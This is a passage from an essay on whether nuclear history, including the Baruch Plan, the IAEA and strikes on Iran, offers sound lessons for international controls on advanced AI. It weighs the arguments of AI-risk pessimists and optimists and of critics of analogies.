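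A defender of the strikes can point out that Iran has lost its known plants and has not tested a bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares could add that they claim only that such enforcement has a precedent, and that they want the coalition to make its threats clear in advance so that it rarely has to act on them. Even so, the attack left inspectors knowing much less, and a ban on AI would depend on inspectors even more. Bombing a data centre would destroy its chips, but copies of the model could survive elsewhere, and nobody would have a figure like 440.9 kilograms for what was missing.

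The target could also be a nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the risk of war because they think the alternative is extinction. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 2 per cent could reasonably think a ban enforced this way was more dangerous than the technology.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments once considered putting a dangerous technology entirely under international control. In March 1946, a group of American officials and scientists, with Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium mines, run every facility able to make material for weapons, and license peaceful uses. The group thought that an agency that only carried out inspections would fall behind the science and fail to recognise new threats.

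The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He had added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start to give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and then discuss how to check compliance. Neither side compromised, and by early 1947 the plan had failed, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, and one of its diplomats had privately told an aide to Baruch that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

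*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that Oppenheimer thought the failure was predictable because the plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". It also describes Soviet leaders as cautiously interested in the original version. Better diplomacy might therefore have helped, but the Department of Energy's account suggests that the Soviet Union never intended to negotiate seriously.

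The episode is evidence against the idea that leaders will restrain a technology once they understand it. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, everybody had seen what it did to two cities, and American officials were warning of disaster. Soviet leaders understood what the bomb could do, and that made them want one. Pessimists can answer that a bomb strengthens its owner and a misaligned superintelligence would not. That difference is real, but a government that doubts the pessimists' theory will see superintelligence as a source of power, as Stalin saw the bomb.

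The order of concessions would be a problem again. A freeze on AI development today would leave American companies ahead, and a study that Hatz discusses concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not find it fair to lock in one country's lead. The plan also relied on control of uranium ore, which was thought to be rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that owning all the mines was no longer practical. Chips could similarly stop being a chokepoint for AI if training keeps getting more efficient.

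Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw a more hopeful lesson from the same years in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people face a technology that could destroy them, although that support "can be tenuous and cynical". For a short time, serious people discussed plans that would normally have sounded absurd.

Governments later managed something more modest. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped some of the superpowers' long-range weapons, as an encouraging example. But partial measures suited nuclear weapons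 because one more warhead hardly changed the danger. Pessimists fear even the first superintelligence, so a treaty that only limited the number would not satisfy them.

### Optimists who want the record without the controls

Optimists face a version of the same charge. Many of them cite eighty years without nuclear war and also oppose strict controls on AI. But nobody was free to make and sell plutonium during those years. Governments owned the weapons, licensed the reactors, restricted exports, inspected one another's plants and occasionally bombed a plant. If those controls helped prevent nuclear war, the record is not a reason to think we can do without similar controls on AI.

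An optimist can avoid this problem in several ways. Mueller argues that the controls mattered little because nobody wanted a nuclear war. That is consistent, but it gives no reassurance about a technology that people do want. Gates instead calls for inspections and an international body for AI. An optimist might also credit engineers more than diplomats, since some of the best evidence is for the tests that made bombs less likely to explode in a crash. That position supports compulsory safety testing of AI but not necessarily a ban.

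Optimists are right, however, that nuclear controls caused harm, including the wars against Iran and much of the secrecy that kept accidents from the public. Pessimists leave this harm out when they call the record good. Optimists can reasonably demand that AI controls do less harm, but the argument from nuclear survival doesn't support that demand.

### Should everyone drop the comparison?

Horowitz and Kahn think that policymakers should drop the nuclear analogy. Nuclear fission has one overwhelmingly important military use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in almost every trade. They argue that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical solutions. They prefer models like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for things that many people have and use.

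Horowitz and Kahn avoid the inconsistency because they reject nuclear-style controls for AI without citing nuclear survival as reassurance. But their alternative relies on an unstated comparison with aviation, where standards improved largely because investigators studied crashes and airlines made changes. That works when each accident does limited damage, which pessimists dispute in the case of superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn doubt the whole idea of superintelligence, so their advice is sound for the AI they have in mind but doesn't address the pessimists' main fear.

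Gibbons would keep the comparison for narrow purposes, such as showing the danger of leaving huge decisions to one person. The larger worry is that talk of a new Manhattan Project encourages a race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". This should trouble pessimists who hope that nuclear comparisons will lead governments to sign treaties. They can't control which part of the history their audience remembers, and the United States is prouder of building the bomb than of the Baruch Plan, its 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

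A more general objection applies to nearly all analogies for AI. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that analogies mislead people who mistake an illustration for an argument, and refers readers to the writer Matthew Barnett, who has criticised most analogies for AI risk. People also tend to pick the comparison that suits them. Someone who compares training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may attack its owner when it grows up, could as easily have compared it to raising a golden retriever. Neither comparison shows how an AI system will behave, so critics want direct arguments about how developers train these systems and what the systems do.

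This is good advice where direct evidence exists, as it does for the break-ins of 2026, but it is harder to follow for systems that nobody has built. Even a forecast that extends current trends relies on a comparison, because it assumes that future systems will resemble present ones. The same post also gives a more workable rule, close to Hesse and Bartha's test. AI and cigarettes have little in common, but if both may do more harm than good, that is some reason to regulate AI as governments regulate cigarettes.

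Hatz goes further by arguing that a comparison can be useful because the two things differ. After searching academic databases and the web, Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Some borrow ideas such as deterrence to describe rivalry over AI more precisely. Others use the Baruch Plan and similar proposals to show that governments have seriously considered giving up a great deal of sovereignty. Many look for approaches that will not work for governing AI. For example, inspectors can weigh uranium but not software, so several of the works conclude that governments should try to control chips instead.

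Hatz's sample is biased because it includes only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so people who thought the comparison worthless are unlikely to appear in it. The review shows how researchers use the nuclear record, but not whether their recommendations would succeed. Hatz also reports these researchers' own warnings that there has been only one nuclear age to study and that we can't see how it would have gone otherwise.

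Lessons of this kind can help pessimists design a better treaty without assuming that AI resembles the bomb. For example, they could avoid Baruch's mistake of asking a rival to accept inspections while the leading country keeps its advantage. But the United States and China might not sign even a better treaty, and the history of 1946 gives little reason to expect that they would agree easily.
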